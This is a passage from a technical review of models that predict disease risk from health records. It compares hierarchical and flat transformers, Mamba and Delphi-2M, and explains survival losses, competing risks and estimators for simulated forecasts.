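| Diabetes | 0.70 / 0.13 | 0.73 / 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.22 | 0.79 / 0.22 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.73 / 0.22 | 0.76 / 0.26 | 0.77 / 0.26 | 0.80 / 0.33 |
| Stroke | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 0.23 | 0.68 / 0.24 | 0.76 / 0.41 |

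Li and colleagues conclude that a pre-trained model needs only 1% of the data to match an untrained one given 5%. That holds, or nearly holds, for three of the diseases, but not for diabetes, where the pre-trained model scores 0.73 and the untrained one 0.79. Pre-training helps most for stroke with 5% of the data. The gain there is 7 points of AUROC and 12 of AUPRC in the article's text, but 8 and 17 in its table.

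Pre-training helped when data were scarce but did not make up for the scarcity. With 5% of the data, about 69,000 patients, the pre-trained model's AUPRC for heart failure was 0.26, compared with 0.77 for Hi-BEHRT trained on all the data. The benefit had largely faded at 20% of the training data, and performance levelled off at about half the data. Pre-training therefore adds little for common diseases in a database the size of CPRD, but it could matter more for a rare disease or a small health system.

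### Results for four diseases

The main comparison used the full training data and a validation set of patients from the same database. Med-BERT and CEHR-BERT had the same input limit as BEHRT. Each cell again gives AUROC and then AUPRC, both averaged over three training runs.

| Disease | BEHRT | Med-BERT | CEHR-BERT | Hi-BEHRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.93 / 0.71 | 0.92 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.74 | 0.96 / 0.77 |
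| Diabetes | 0.88 / 0.66 | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.92 / 0.73 | 0.93 / 0.74 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.91 / 0.76 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.91 / 0.77 | 0.93 / 0.79 |
| Stroke | 0.89 / 0.76 | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.78 | 0.90 / 0.79 |

Hi-BEHRT has the highest score throughout, but the size of its lead depends on the model it is compared with. In their preprint, Li and colleagues compared it only with BEHRT, which it beats by 0.05 in diabetes. The journal version added CEHR-BERT, which Hi-BEHRT beats by 0.01 in diabetes and by no more than 0.02 in AUROC for any disease. They report that the lead over CEHR-BERT is statistically significant.

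To find out whether the longer input explained the improvement, Li and colleagues scored patients with up to 256 entries separately from those with more. Every model received the complete record of the short-record patients. Because cases are more common among people with long records, they also scored a version of the long-record group from which they had removed cases at random until its case rate matched the short-record group's. The AUROCs for CEHR-BERT and Hi-BEHRT were:

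| Disease | Up to 256 entries: CEHR-BERT | Up to 256 entries: Hi-BEHRT | Over 256, matched case rate: CEHR-BERT | Over 256, matched case rate: Hi-BEHRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Diabetes | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Stroke | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

For kidney disease and stroke, Hi-BEHRT predicts better than CEHR-BERT only for patients whose older entries don't fit in CEHR-BERT's input. This is consistent with the older entries accounting for the improvement. The overall gain for stroke is small because about two thirds of patients have short records, which fit in full.

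For heart failure, however, the additional history cannot be the direct cause of Hi-BEHRT's lead, which is just as large among patients whose whole record fitted into every model. Li and colleagues suggest that the flat models learned mainly from long records, where most heart failure cases are, and so did worse on short ones. Hi-BEHRT's local windows may have helped it avoid this problem. Tuning could also explain the lead, because Li and colleagues tuned Hi-BEHRT on the heart failure task but ran the flat models with settings from an earlier study of BEHRT. No experiment in the paper separates these explanations.

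The comparison also didn't include a flat transformer given all 1,220 entries. Hi-BEHRT differed from the other models in both input length and design, so the results support using more of the record but don't show how much the hierarchy contributed. Li and colleagues don't report calibration or any test outside CPRD. The way they chose cases and controls may have raised every model's scores, so the differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves.

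### Which entries are worth the extra length

Much of the extra length comes from drugs and tests. In the heart failure cohort, the average patient had 95 medication codes, 80 test codes and 19 diagnoses. Li and colleagues started with diagnoses and medications, then included one more kind of entry at a time to see what each added.

Tests, blood pressure readings and smoking status improved the heart failure forecast most. Procedures, body mass index and drinking status made little difference. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to how often each kind of data appears in the records. For instance, there were 960 procedure codes, but patients had only about four procedure entries each, so the model had few examples of any one code.

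Blood pressure improved predictions more than smoking status did. Since the two seemed to appear about equally often in the records, Li and colleagues concluded that blood pressure is the more important predictor. But their count of smoking entries is doubtful, because their table lists exactly the same averages for smoking status as for diagnoses in all four disease cohorts, which looks like a copying error. If smoking entries were much rarer, that alone could explain why blood pressure helped more.

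### Windows or visits

Hi-BEHRT divides a record into windows without regard to where visits begin and end, so a window may start halfway through a hospital stay and separate a diagnosis from the drug prescribed for it. This should matter little in general practice records. The average visit in the heart failure cohort had 4.4 codes, and the windows overlap enough that any visit of up to 20 entries appears whole in at least one of them. Hospital admissions are far longer, averaging about 223 entries after processing for a transformer in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. Hi-BEHRT would spread a typical one over about nine windows.

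Several newer models use the visit as the unit. GT-BEHRT, discussed in *Translational Gaps in Graph Transformers for Longitudinal EHR Prediction* (2026), represents the codes in each visit as a graph, summarizes each graph, and passes the summaries to a transformer that works across time. RAVEN, described in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026), uses a flat transformer of 512 tokens but lets each token draw on everything in its own visit and earlier ones.

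Sun, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, also changed the order of the steps. Hi-BEHRT finishes all its local processing before it compares windows. By then it has reduced the 7,500 numbers that represent a window's 50 entries to 150, and the global transformer cannot recover the lost detail. NEST alternates between the two levels. In each layer, the entries of a visit first exchange information with one another and with a summary token for that visit. The summary tokens of all visits then exchange information, and in the next layer they pass it back to the entries. The model can therefore take a diabetes diagnosis from 2006 into account when it processes a kidney test from 2009, while it still holds the details of both visits.

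Sun and colleagues offer a proof that alternating preserves more information than working in two stages, as Hi-BEHRT does. They compare the information in NEST's summaries and entries combined with the information in a two-stage model's summaries alone. However, NEST's forecasts use only the final summary token, so the proof does not establish that they will be better. A simulation gives more direct support. With equal numbers of parameters, the alternating design did better at every noise level, and its lead grew with depth. But Sun and colleagues defined the simulated outcome to depend on how single entries interact with the rest of the history, which favours their design.

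They also rebuilt five earlier models with matching layer sizes and tested them on MIMIC-IV. The table shows AUROCs for three of the five tasks and leaves out one flat model, MOTOR. CORE-BEHRT is a flat model that refines BEHRT.

| Model | Design | Death in hospital | Readmission within 30 days | Stay over 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-BEHRT | Fixed windows, two stages | 0.890 | 0.688 | 0.820 |
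| GT-BEHRT | Visits, two stages | 0.938 | 0.708 | 0.848 |
| CEHR-BERT | Flat | 0.931 | 0.706 | 0.852 |
| CORE-BEHRT | Flat | 0.930 | 0.710 | 0.862 |
| NEST | Visits, alternating | 0.956 | 0.725 | 0.888 |

Hi-BEHRT had the lowest average score on all five tasks, although it had beaten CEHR-BERT in the British data. Using visits as units did not fully solve the problem, since GT-BEHRT, which does this, beat the flat models at predicting death but not length of stay.

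These tasks are a weak test of how well a model uses long histories, though, because the patients had only 2.4 admissions on average. When Sun and colleagues removed all attention between admissions from a model as large as NEST, the AUROC for death fell only from 0.956 to 0.945, so most of the useful information was probably in the current admission. Some of NEST's lead may also come from its size, since it has 120 million parameters and a flat transformer with the same layer settings has 77 million. A smaller NEST without attention between admissions had an AUROC of 0.929 for death, about the same as CORE-BEHRT.

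Another of their datasets, covering half a million children with about 15 visits each and ten entries per visit, more closely resembles general practice records. Here NEST scored 0.742 for autism and 0.738 for recurrent ear infections, compared with 0.738 and 0.730 for CORE-BEHRT. With short visits, the advantage of a visit-level hierarchy over a flat transformer nearly disappeared. Like Li and colleagues, Sun and colleagues did not assess calibration.

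### Other ways to handle a long record

Sparse attention uses a single transformer but lets each entry attend to only some of the others. In Longformer, a model for long documents, each token attends to its near neighbours and to a few global tokens that connect to every token. If each of 1,220 entries attended to its 50 nearest, eight layers would need about 0.49 million scores per head, close to Hi-BEHRT's 0.40 million. By the last layer, information could travel about 200 entries in either direction, and further only through the global tokens. Unlike Hi-BEHRT, the model would keep every entry separate through the last layer. Li and colleagues recommended testing Longformer on patient records. Sun and colleagues included it in their comparison of computing requirements, but not in their prediction tests.

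State-space models such as Mamba do not use attention. Mamba reads the record in order and updates a fixed-size state at each token, so doubling the record's length only doubles the computation. The disadvantage is that the state has to hold whatever the model will need later, although Mamba can learn which tokens should change the state and which it can largely ignore.

In *Context Clues*, Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2024) tested how much a longer input improves predictions. They pre-trained 16 models on the records of 2.5 million patients from an American academic hospital, using four architectures and input limits from 512 to 16,384 tokens. They then fitted a logistic regression to each model's output for 14 tasks, including predicting abnormal laboratory results, readmission and new diagnoses within a year. The Mamba model with a 16,384-token limit had the highest average AUROC, 0.807,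 compared with 0.777 for the best earlier model, which had a 512-token limit.

That comparison changes both the input length and the architecture, so comparing Mamba with itself better isolates the effect of length. Increasing Mamba's input from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens lowered its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, by 5 to 9%. The improvement held for patients with regular and irregular histories, and for those with few and many repeated codes. Llama, a newer transformer design, also improved between 512 and 4,096 tokens, but Wornow and colleagues did not have the computing power to test the transformers on longer inputs. Hyena, another architecture built for long sequences, became sharply worse beyond 4,096 tokens.

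Mamba's advantage is less clear on short records. In *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure*, the Swedish study of hospital patients newly diagnosed with heart failure, the median history was 153 events. With a limit of 512 tokens, the AUPRC for death within a year was 0.574 for Llama, 0.572 for Mamba2, 0.559 for Mamba and 0.540 for BERT, although the confidence intervals overlap. Averaging repeated measurements within each day, a simple form of compression that needs no second transformer, raised Llama's score to 0.582. *HyMaTE* (2025) combines Mamba with attention in one model.

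A developer with enough computing power can instead extend the input limit of an ordinary transformer. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 40 layers and 4.3 billion parameters, trained on a database of more than 300 million patients owned by Epic, an American supplier of health record software. Nagarathnam and colleagues first trained it on stretches of 8,192 tokens, then extended the limit to 16,384 to make room for new kinds of data and longer forecasts. If every token attends to every other, the longer limit requires 268 million attention scores per head and layer, 180 times as many as for 1,220 entries. Even with this limit, they leave out some data, for example by keeping only the latest reading of each vital sign in any six-hour window. They also changed the model's size, vocabulary and training, so their results do not show what the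 longer input contributed.

### Whether hierarchy still pays

For records as long as those in CPRD, saving computation is no longer a strong reason to use a hierarchy. Sun and colleagues measured the memory use and speed of six designs at 2,048 tokens on a current graphics processor. The hierarchical model NEST needed 34.9 GiB of memory, while a standard transformer needed 52.8 GiB, or 35.9 GiB with a memory-efficient way of computing attention that gives the same result. NEST was still faster, at about 90,000 tokens per second compared with 65,000, but Nyströmformer, a flat model that approximates attention, almost matched it at 89,000. A hierarchy should save more computation as records get longer, so it could still be worthwhile for records of tens of thousands of tokens.

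The evidence that a hierarchical transformer forecasts better depends on the type of hierarchy. NEST's results favour one that groups entries by visit and passes information back to single entries, at least for hospital stays with hundreds of entries. Nothing since Hi-BEHRT's own paper supports fixed windows, and the one direct comparison goes against them. However, that comparison used short hospital histories, and Hi-BEHRT's windows were designed for years of brief GP visits. A five-year forecasting test that gave a flat transformer, NEST and Hi-BEHRT the same 1,220 entries from general practice would settle the matter, but none of these studies includes one.

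Architecture may also matter less than other decisions. In *One Loss to Rule Them All*, Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026) improved average results with both a transformer and Mamba by changing only the pre-training task. The models learned to predict when events would happen and what their values would be.

In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) rebuilt twelve models in one framework and tested them on two hospital databases, using ten clinical tasks and ten randomly generated ones for each. Gradient-boosted trees, a non-neural method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, ranked first in every setting. BEHRT was always among the bottom three, perhaps partly because it received only infrequently recorded kinds of data, such as diagnoses. Pollet and McDermott included Hi-BEHRT in their survey of 49 models but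 did not test it.

The trees did well because of their input. An older version of boosted trees, with a small set of features chosen by clinicians, did much worse. For MIMIC-IV, the software calculated nearly six million features, which summarise every code in the vocabulary over several periods before the forecast. A patient with ten entries and a patient with ten thousand have the same set of features, so the length of the record is no longer a problem. The method loses the exact order of events and was among the slowest to train. Pollet and McDermott used only hospital and intensive care data, so their ranking may not hold for forecasts from decades of general practice records. Even so, a hierarchical transformer should have to beat boosted trees that use the full record, as well as a flat transformer that has lost part of it.

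## From model output to a risk over time

A transformer's last layer outputs a list of numbers, *h*, that summarizes the patient's record, and a final step turns *h* into a forecast. Developers can design that step in several ways, and their choice determines what the forecast means and how much the model can learn from patients with incomplete follow-up.

### One probability for one period

The simplest output is a single probability, such as Joan's risk of heart failure within five years. The model multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum *z* into the range between 0 and 1:

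$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w^{\top}h + b$$

A sum of −2 gives a risk of 12%. For training, the outcome *y* is 1 if the patient had the event within five years and 0 if not. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

A forecast of 12% gives a loss of 2.1 if Joan develops heart failure and 0.13 if she does not. Across many patients with the same record, the average loss is lowest when the forecast equals the share who have the event. Training to minimize this loss therefore tends to produce good calibration as well as good ranking, at least for the training population.

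The output covers only the chosen horizon, and a diagnosis in the first month counts the same as one in the fifth year. If Joan moves away after two years without a diagnosis, *y* is unknown. Counting people like her as non-cases makes the disease look too rare, but leaving them out makes it look too common, because people diagnosed before moving stay in the data.

### A curve that uses incomplete follow-up

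A survival model can learn from Joan's two years without guessing what happened afterwards. It divides the horizon into intervals and gives each interval *k* a probability *f* that the first diagnosis falls within it. The survival curve *S* is the chance of still being free of the disease at the end of each interval:

$$S_k = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j$$

Suppose the model gives Joan probabilities of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 4% for the five years from March 2010. Her curve falls from 99% after one year to 88% after five, so her five-year risk is again 12%. The loss depends on how her follow-up ends:

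$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\log f_k & \text{if she has a first diagnosis in interval } k\\ -\log S_k & \text{if her record stops in interval } k \text{ without one}\end{cases}$$

If a hospital diagnoses her with heart failure in June 2013, in the fourth year, the loss is −log 0.03, and training raises that year's probability. If she moves in February 2012, at the end of the second year, the loss is −log 0.97, which penalises only the 3% risk forecast for the two years she is known to have stayed free of heart failure. Like QRISK3's Cox model, this method assumes that people who leave have the same risk as similar people who stay, but it lets each patient's curve have its own shape.

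MOTOR, a transformer from 2024, extends time-to-event training from one disease to a large set of codes, predicting the time to the next occurrence of each. Jing and colleagues explain that treating codes separately avoids the unstable rate estimates that can arise when a model predicts the time to the next event of any kind. The estimates become unstable when a doctor enters several codes at once, because the gaps between events are then close to zero.

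Their own training loss, ORA, also covers the value that comes with an event, such as the result of a blood test. Statisticians call such a value a "mark", so this is a marked time-to-event loss. For each code *m*, the model fills in a table *P* of probabilities, with a row for each time interval *k* and a column for each range of values *l*:

$$\text{loss}_m = \begin{cases} -\log P^m_{k,l} & \text{if the code next appears in interval } k \text{ with a value in range } l\\[4pt] -\log\left(1-\sum_{j\le k}\sum_{l} P^m_{j,l}\right) & \text{if the record stops in interval } k \text{ first}\end{cases}$$

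One cell might hold the chance that Joan's next kidney test comes within three months and gives a result in the highest fifth. A diagnosis has no value, so the model adds up each row to get probabilities for timing alone. The total loss is the sum of the losses for all codes, which treats their next occurrences as independent given the patient's history. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification.

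To isolate the effect of the loss, they trained the same transformer on the same input in three ways. They then fitted a small model to each version's output for each task, such as predicting death in hospital, a heart attack, a stroke or liver disease. The table averages their results for MIMIC-IV and for Columbia University's medical centre.

| What the model learned to predict | MIMIC-IV, AUROC | MIMIC-IV, C-index | Columbia, AUROC | Columbia, C-index |
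|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next code | 0.776 | 0.735 | 0.792 | 0.674 |
| The time to each code | 0.795 | 0.817 | 0.823 | 0.732 |
| The time and value of each code (ORA) | 0.800 | 0.815 | 0.834 | 0.755 |

Most of the gain came from predicting times. Adding values raised three of the averages a little further and left the fourth about the same. MOTOR had average AUROCs of 0.795 and 0.813, close to those in the middle row. Values mattered more for predicting laboratory results. In MIMIC-IV, the share of variation in platelet counts that the model explained rose from 0.31 to 0.61, although simply repeating the patient's latest count explained 0.91. Jing and colleagues did not report whether the predicted risks were calibrated.

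### Delphi-2M and a rate for every disease

A model can also predict a rate for each disease, meaning how often it would occur per person per day. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They built Delphi-2M by modifying GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that generates text by predicting each fragment from all the fragments before it. Delphi-2M instead predicts the next diagnosis and how long it will take to appear.

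For each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death, the final layer produces a number *z*, and the rate is λ = e^*z*. The model treats every possible event as having its own random waiting time, and the event with the shortest wait happens next. If Λ is the sum of all the rates, then

$$P(\text{next event is } j) = \frac{\lambda_j}{\Lambda}, \qquad P(\text{next event within } t) = 1 - e^{-\Lambda t}$$

The loss has one part for the identity of the next event and another for the waiting time *T*. Added together, they simplify:

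$$\text{loss} = -\log\frac{\lambda_j}{\Lambda} - \left(\log\Lambda - \Lambda T\right) = -\log\lambda_j + \Lambda T$$

The first term rewards a high rate for the disease that occurred. The second penalises high rates for all diseases, in proportion to the time that passed without any event.

GPT-2 numbers the positions in a text, but a position number doesn't show whether two diagnoses were a day or twenty years apart. Delphi-2M therefore encodes the patient's age in days, using sine and cosine functions. Shmatko and colleagues also prevented the model from using one code to predict another with the same date. They scattered "no event" tokens through each history, one every five years on average, and the model updates its rates at each of them. Without these tokens, a person with no diagnoses between 20 and 45 would still have the rates predicted at 20, because the rates stay constant between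 tokens.

Delphi-2M's training data came from 402,799 UK Biobank volunteers, who were between 37 and 73 when they joined. The input was the first occurrence of each diagnosis, coded to three characters of ICD-10, plus sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking, but no prescriptions or blood tests. The model has 2.2 million parameters; Curiosity-0826-4B has about 2,000 times as many. In tests of different model sizes, about two million parameters worked best for this amount of data.

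Among 100,639 other Biobank participants, the average AUROC across diagnoses was about 0.76. Shmatko and colleagues calculated it separately for men and women and within five-year age bands, so the higher rate of illness among older people did not raise the figure. It is therefore not comparable with QRISK3's 0.88, which was calculated across women aged 25 to 84.

The average AUROC of 0.76 also comes from forecasts made at the last entry before each diagnosis. By then the patient may already be acutely ill, or doctors may be narrowing down the cause of existing symptoms. This probably helps explain why the AUROC for death was as high as 0.97. The average fell to 0.70, a figure more relevant to prevention, when the model could use only records from at least ten years before the diagnosis.

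Delphi-2M ranked people by risk about as well as established scores did for cardiovascular disease and dementia, and better than they did for death. For diabetes, it did worse than a single blood test, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. Doctors use HbA1c to diagnose diabetes, so the test can detect the disease as it develops, while Delphi-2M has to infer it from other diagnoses and body weight.

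Shmatko and colleagues then applied the model, without refitting it, to 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80. They used hospital diagnoses up to the start of 2016 to predict new diagnoses during 2017. The Danish registers had no data on smoking, drinking or weight. The average AUROC was 0.67, about 0.02 lower than the 0.69 in a British test with the same one-year gap. Comparing 0.67 with the headline 0.76 would exaggerate how much accuracy the model lost in the move to Denmark.

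The paper describes the predicted rates as closely matching the observed ones within five-year age bands in UK Biobank. Its main text gives no calibration result for Denmark, so it is unclear whether people there with a predicted rate of 1% a year develop the disease at about that rate.

Some of what Delphi-2M learned reflects how UK Biobank collected its data. Hospital records were missing for some participants and periods, and this affected the model's predictions. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates ten times higher on average in people who already had another hospital diagnosis. For sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, the predicted rate was eight times higher. People who have been in hospital are often sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of these associations are artefacts of incomplete data.

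### When death comes first

Turning a rate into a risk over several years raises the question of what to do about death. Suppose a man's yearly rates are 0.01 for heart failure and 0.03 for death, and that both stay constant for ten years. If death is ignored, his ten-year risk of heart failure is

$$1 - e^{-0.01 \times 10} = 9.5\%$$

If death is counted as a competing event, the calculation has two factors. The first is the chance that heart failure is the event that happens first, and the second is the chance that either event happens within ten years:

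$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.03}\left(1 - e^{-(0.01+0.03)\times 10}\right) = 0.25 \times 33.0\% = 8.2\%$$

Of 1,000 such men, about 82 would develop heart failure, 247 would die without it and 670 would reach the end of the decade with neither. The 9.5% figure describes an imaginary population in which nobody dies of anything else. A survival model gives this kind of figure if it treats death as censoring, as though a man who died had only moved away. ORA's loss also treats death as censoring, because it does not distinguish records that end in death from records that end for other reasons.

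The two answers differ more for older and sicker people. With a yearly death rate of 0.10, the first calculation still gives 9.5%, but the second gives 6.1%. Over a single year at the original rates, both are close to 1%.

Delphi-2M includes death among its competing events, which should give the lower and more realistic figure. However, everyone in UK Biobank was alive when they joined, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment, and the model reproduces this gap. Where this makes its death rates too low, the model overestimates the long-term risk of disease.

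The example assumes constant rates, which is unrealistic over ten years. Heart failure becomes more common with age, and a heart attack in year three would change the man's rates from then on. The effects of past illnesses also fade. In Delphi-2M, sepsis and heart attacks raise the death rate for less than five years, while many cancers raise it for longer. Extending today's death rate over ten years would therefore greatly overstate the risk of death for a patient who has just recovered from sepsis.

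### Counting simulated futures

Delphi-2M can allow for these changes by simulating the patient's future one event at a time. It draws a random waiting time for every possible event, adds the one with the shortest wait to the record, and recalculates all the rates. It then repeats the process until the patient dies or the simulation reaches its age limit. After *K* simulations, the estimated risk is the proportion in which the disease occurs before the horizon:

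$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{disease occurs before the horizon in future } i\right]$$

If 12 of 100 simulated futures for Joan include heart failure within five years, her estimated risk is 12%. The method accounts for competing events automatically, because a simulated patient who dies gets no further diagnoses. The same futures can be used to estimate her risk of every other disease in the vocabulary.

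Shmatko and colleagues tested the simulations on about 63,600 people by generating one future for each person from their records up to age 60. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12 to 13% for a method that used only age and sex. Twenty years later, the figure for Delphi-2M had fallen below 14%.

A low hit rate is partly unavoidable. If 12% of patients like Joan develop heart failure, even a perfect model would leave it out of 88% of her simulated futures, even if she later develops it. Comparing the model with predictions from age and sex alone is more informative. Medical history added four or five percentage points to the hit rate at first and at most about two after twenty years.

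The simulations were more accurate for groups, closely reproducing the rates of disease at ages 70 to 75, including differences between smokers and non-smokers. Shmatko and colleagues also trained a new copy of the model only on 400,000 simulated lives. This copy had an average AUROC of 0.74 when tested on real people, so the simulated lives preserved most of the patterns needed for ranking people by risk.

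### Reducing the noise in simulated forecasts

An estimate from simulated futures varies by chance, even when the patient's record and the model stay the same. Its standard error, the typical size of this variation, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

For the man with a true model risk of 8.2%, 100 simulated futures give a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. One run might put his risk at 5% and the next at 11%, on either side of a 10% treatment threshold. Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point would take about 3,000 futures.

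The risk of a rare disease is even harder to estimate by simulation. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* gives the example of an outcome that affects one patient in 10,000. A patient with ten times the average risk has a 90% chance of showing no events in 100 simulated futures, and would then get the same score of zero as almost everyone else. More simulations take a lot of computing time. Reproducing one earlier study took over 1,500 hours on A100 graphics processors.

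The paper proposes two estimators that use information the simulation normally throws away. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, but counting uses only the token that it happens to draw. SCOPE (Sum of Conditional Outcome Probability Estimates) instead adds up the outcome's probability *p* at each step, stopping when the outcome occurs or the future reaches its end:

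$$\text{SCOPE} = \sum_{t} p_t$$

REACH (Risk Estimation from Anticipated Conditional Hazards) prevents the outcome from occurring in the simulation, but keeps a record of the probability it would have had at each step. It then calculates the chance that the outcome would have occurred at least once:

$$\text{REACH} = 1 - \prod_{t}\left(1-p_t\right)$$

Suppose one simulated future for Joan has four steps, at which heart failure has probabilities of 1%, 2%, 3% and 2%, and the simulation never draws it. Counting scores this future as 0, SCOPE as 1% + 2% + 3% + 2% = 8%, and REACH as 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 7.8%. If the simulation had drawn heart failure at the second step, counting would score the future as 1 and SCOPE as 1% + 2% = 3%. REACH would return to just before that step and generate a different continuation without heart failure. Each method's forecast is its average score over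 all the futures.

Both estimators are unbiased, so over many runs they average to the same risk as counting. REACH never has a higher variance than counting or SCOPE, for any model or outcome. SCOPE has no such guarantee, and its total can exceed 1 when the outcome is likely at many steps. Capping the total at 1 would introduce a bias. SCOPE's advantage is that it can reuse one set of futures for every outcome, whereas REACH has to generate new continuations for each one.

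The experiments used hospital stays from MIMIC-IV and the University of Chicago. After the first 24 hours of each stay, a model simulated up to 100 futures for the rest of it. The table shows how many times fewer tokens each estimator needed than counting did to come within 0.01 of the AUROC that counting achieved with 100 futures.

| Outcome | SCOPE, MIMIC-IV | REACH, MIMIC-IV | SCOPE, Chicago | REACH, Chicago |
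|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely high sodium | 85.0 | 83.3 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Death in hospital | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Anaemia | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Admission to intensive care | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Median of all outcomes | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Calibration was about the same for all three methods. The efficiency gains were largest for rare outcomes that could occur in many patients with little warning. They were smallest for admission to intensive care, probably because earlier entries in the record usually signal it. After those entries, the model is nearly certain whether the patient will be admitted, so there is little randomness left to remove.

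Neither estimator can correct errors in the model. If Delphi-2M's death rates are too low, REACH will estimate the same wrong risk more precisely. Both also require a single token for the outcome. Heart failure meets this requirement because it has its own three-character ICD-10 code, but QRISK3's outcome combines several diseases, so a developer would first have to add a token for the combination. These experiments also did not simulate decades of general practice records, where each simulated future would contain many more steps and the model's errors could build up.

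### Asking for the risk directly

Chandak, Kondas and colleagues (2026), in *EveryQuery*, dispense with simulation. Their model takes a patient's latest 256 events together with a question, such as whether a heart failure code will appear within five years, and returns a probability. It combines the record and the time window *w* into a list of numbers *h*, then compares that list with the embedding *E* of the code *c*:

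$$p = \sigma\left(h_w^{\top}E_c + \beta_c\right)$$

Here σ is the function that converted *z* into a probability at the start of this section, and β is a constant for each code. The output is again the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, but after training the user can choose the disease and the period. Chandak and colleagues trained the model on five million combinations of patient histories and random questions, with windows that lasted from one day to five years or ended at an event such as discharge. For each window, the model learned the answers for all codes in the vocabulary at once.

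They compared EveryQuery with a model that simulated 20 futures per patient. NWICU is a smaller database of intensive care patients.

| Dataset | EveryQuery's mean AUROC | Lead over simulation | Tasks won | Lead in C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 0.849 | 0.143 | 100% | 0.164 |
| Large academic medical centre | 0.836 | 0.127 | 94% | 0.071 |
| NWICU | 0.866 | 0.016 | 67% | 0.026 |

The NWICU differences could be due to chance. On the other two datasets, EveryQuery's lead was greatest for rare outcomes, where counting 20 simulated futures works least well. Twenty futures allow only 21 different scores, and for a rare disease nearly every patient scores zero. AUROC gives each tied pair half credit, the same as random guessing would earn on average. Chandak and colleagues did not apply SCOPE or REACH to the simulations, so part of the lead may come from sampling noise rather than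 better modelling of patients.

At the academic medical centre, EveryQuery was better than counting at predicting death within a year among outpatients in general, with an AUROC of 0.921 compared with 0.855. But it was worse at predicting common events, such as another outpatient visit within a year (0.543 against 0.720) or an emergency visit (0.728 against 0.821). Counting works better for common events because they appear in many of the 20 futures.

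The saving in computation is harder to dispute, since the simulations needed 582 times as many operations per question as EveryQuery. Even a single simulated future would take roughly 29 times as many, partly because the simulating model has nearly five times as many parameters. But a hospital that wants the risks of hundreds of diseases over several periods would have to run EveryQuery on many questions, whereas one set of simulations can provide all the risks.

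Risks predicted separately for different time windows can also be inconsistent. A patient's ten-year risk cannot be lower than their five-year risk. A survival curve built from interval probabilities always meets this condition, but EveryQuery's predictions are not constrained to do so. When Chandak and colleagues lengthened the window step by step, the predicted risk never fell by more than a negligible amount for 98.5% of patient and code pairs in MIMIC-IV, compared with 87.5% in NWICU.

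The wording of the question matters too. For many of the test tasks, Chandak and colleagues asked for the risk assuming the patient would neither die nor leave the database during the window. A doctor can't know on the index date whether that will hold. For the man in the earlier example, the useful question is how likely he is to develop heart failure, allowing for the chance that he dies first.

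### ALADYNOULLI, a model without a transformer

Forecasting many diseases together does not require a transformer. ALADYNOULLI is a Bayesian model, which means that it starts from assumptions about how diseases cluster and change with age, and updates them with data. Its central idea is the "signature", a group of diseases that tend to occur in the same people. According to *Aladynoulli Documentation* (2026), the probability that person *i* develops disease *d* at time *t* is

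$$\pi_{i,d,t} = \kappa \sum_{k} \theta_{i,k,t}\,\phi_{k,d,t}$$

Here θ is the person's share in signature *k*, φ is the probability of the disease under that signature, and κ is a scaling factor. Each person's shares add up to 1, change smoothly over time and depend partly on inherited genetic risk. Suppose Joan's shares are 50% in a cardiovascular signature, 30% in a metabolic one and 20% in a healthy one, and that these signatures carry yearly heart failure probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0.1%. With κ set to 1, her risk for the year is 1.0% + 0.3% + 0.02%, or about 1.3%. A doctor could see that most of it comes from the cardiovascular signature. Delphi-2M's rates have no such breakdown, although Shmatko and colleagues estimated the influence of each earlier diagnosis by masking it and running the model again.

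ASCO AI in Oncology's *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (2026) reports that the developers applied ALADYNOULLI to 348 diseases in more than 683,000 people from UK Biobank, a Boston health system and the American research programme All of Us. They found 21 signatures, which had largely similar make-up in all three datasets. For predicting breast cancer within one year among women, the model had an AUROC of 0.782, compared with 0.549 for the Gail model, an established risk calculator that did barely better than chance here and so was an easy baseline to beat.

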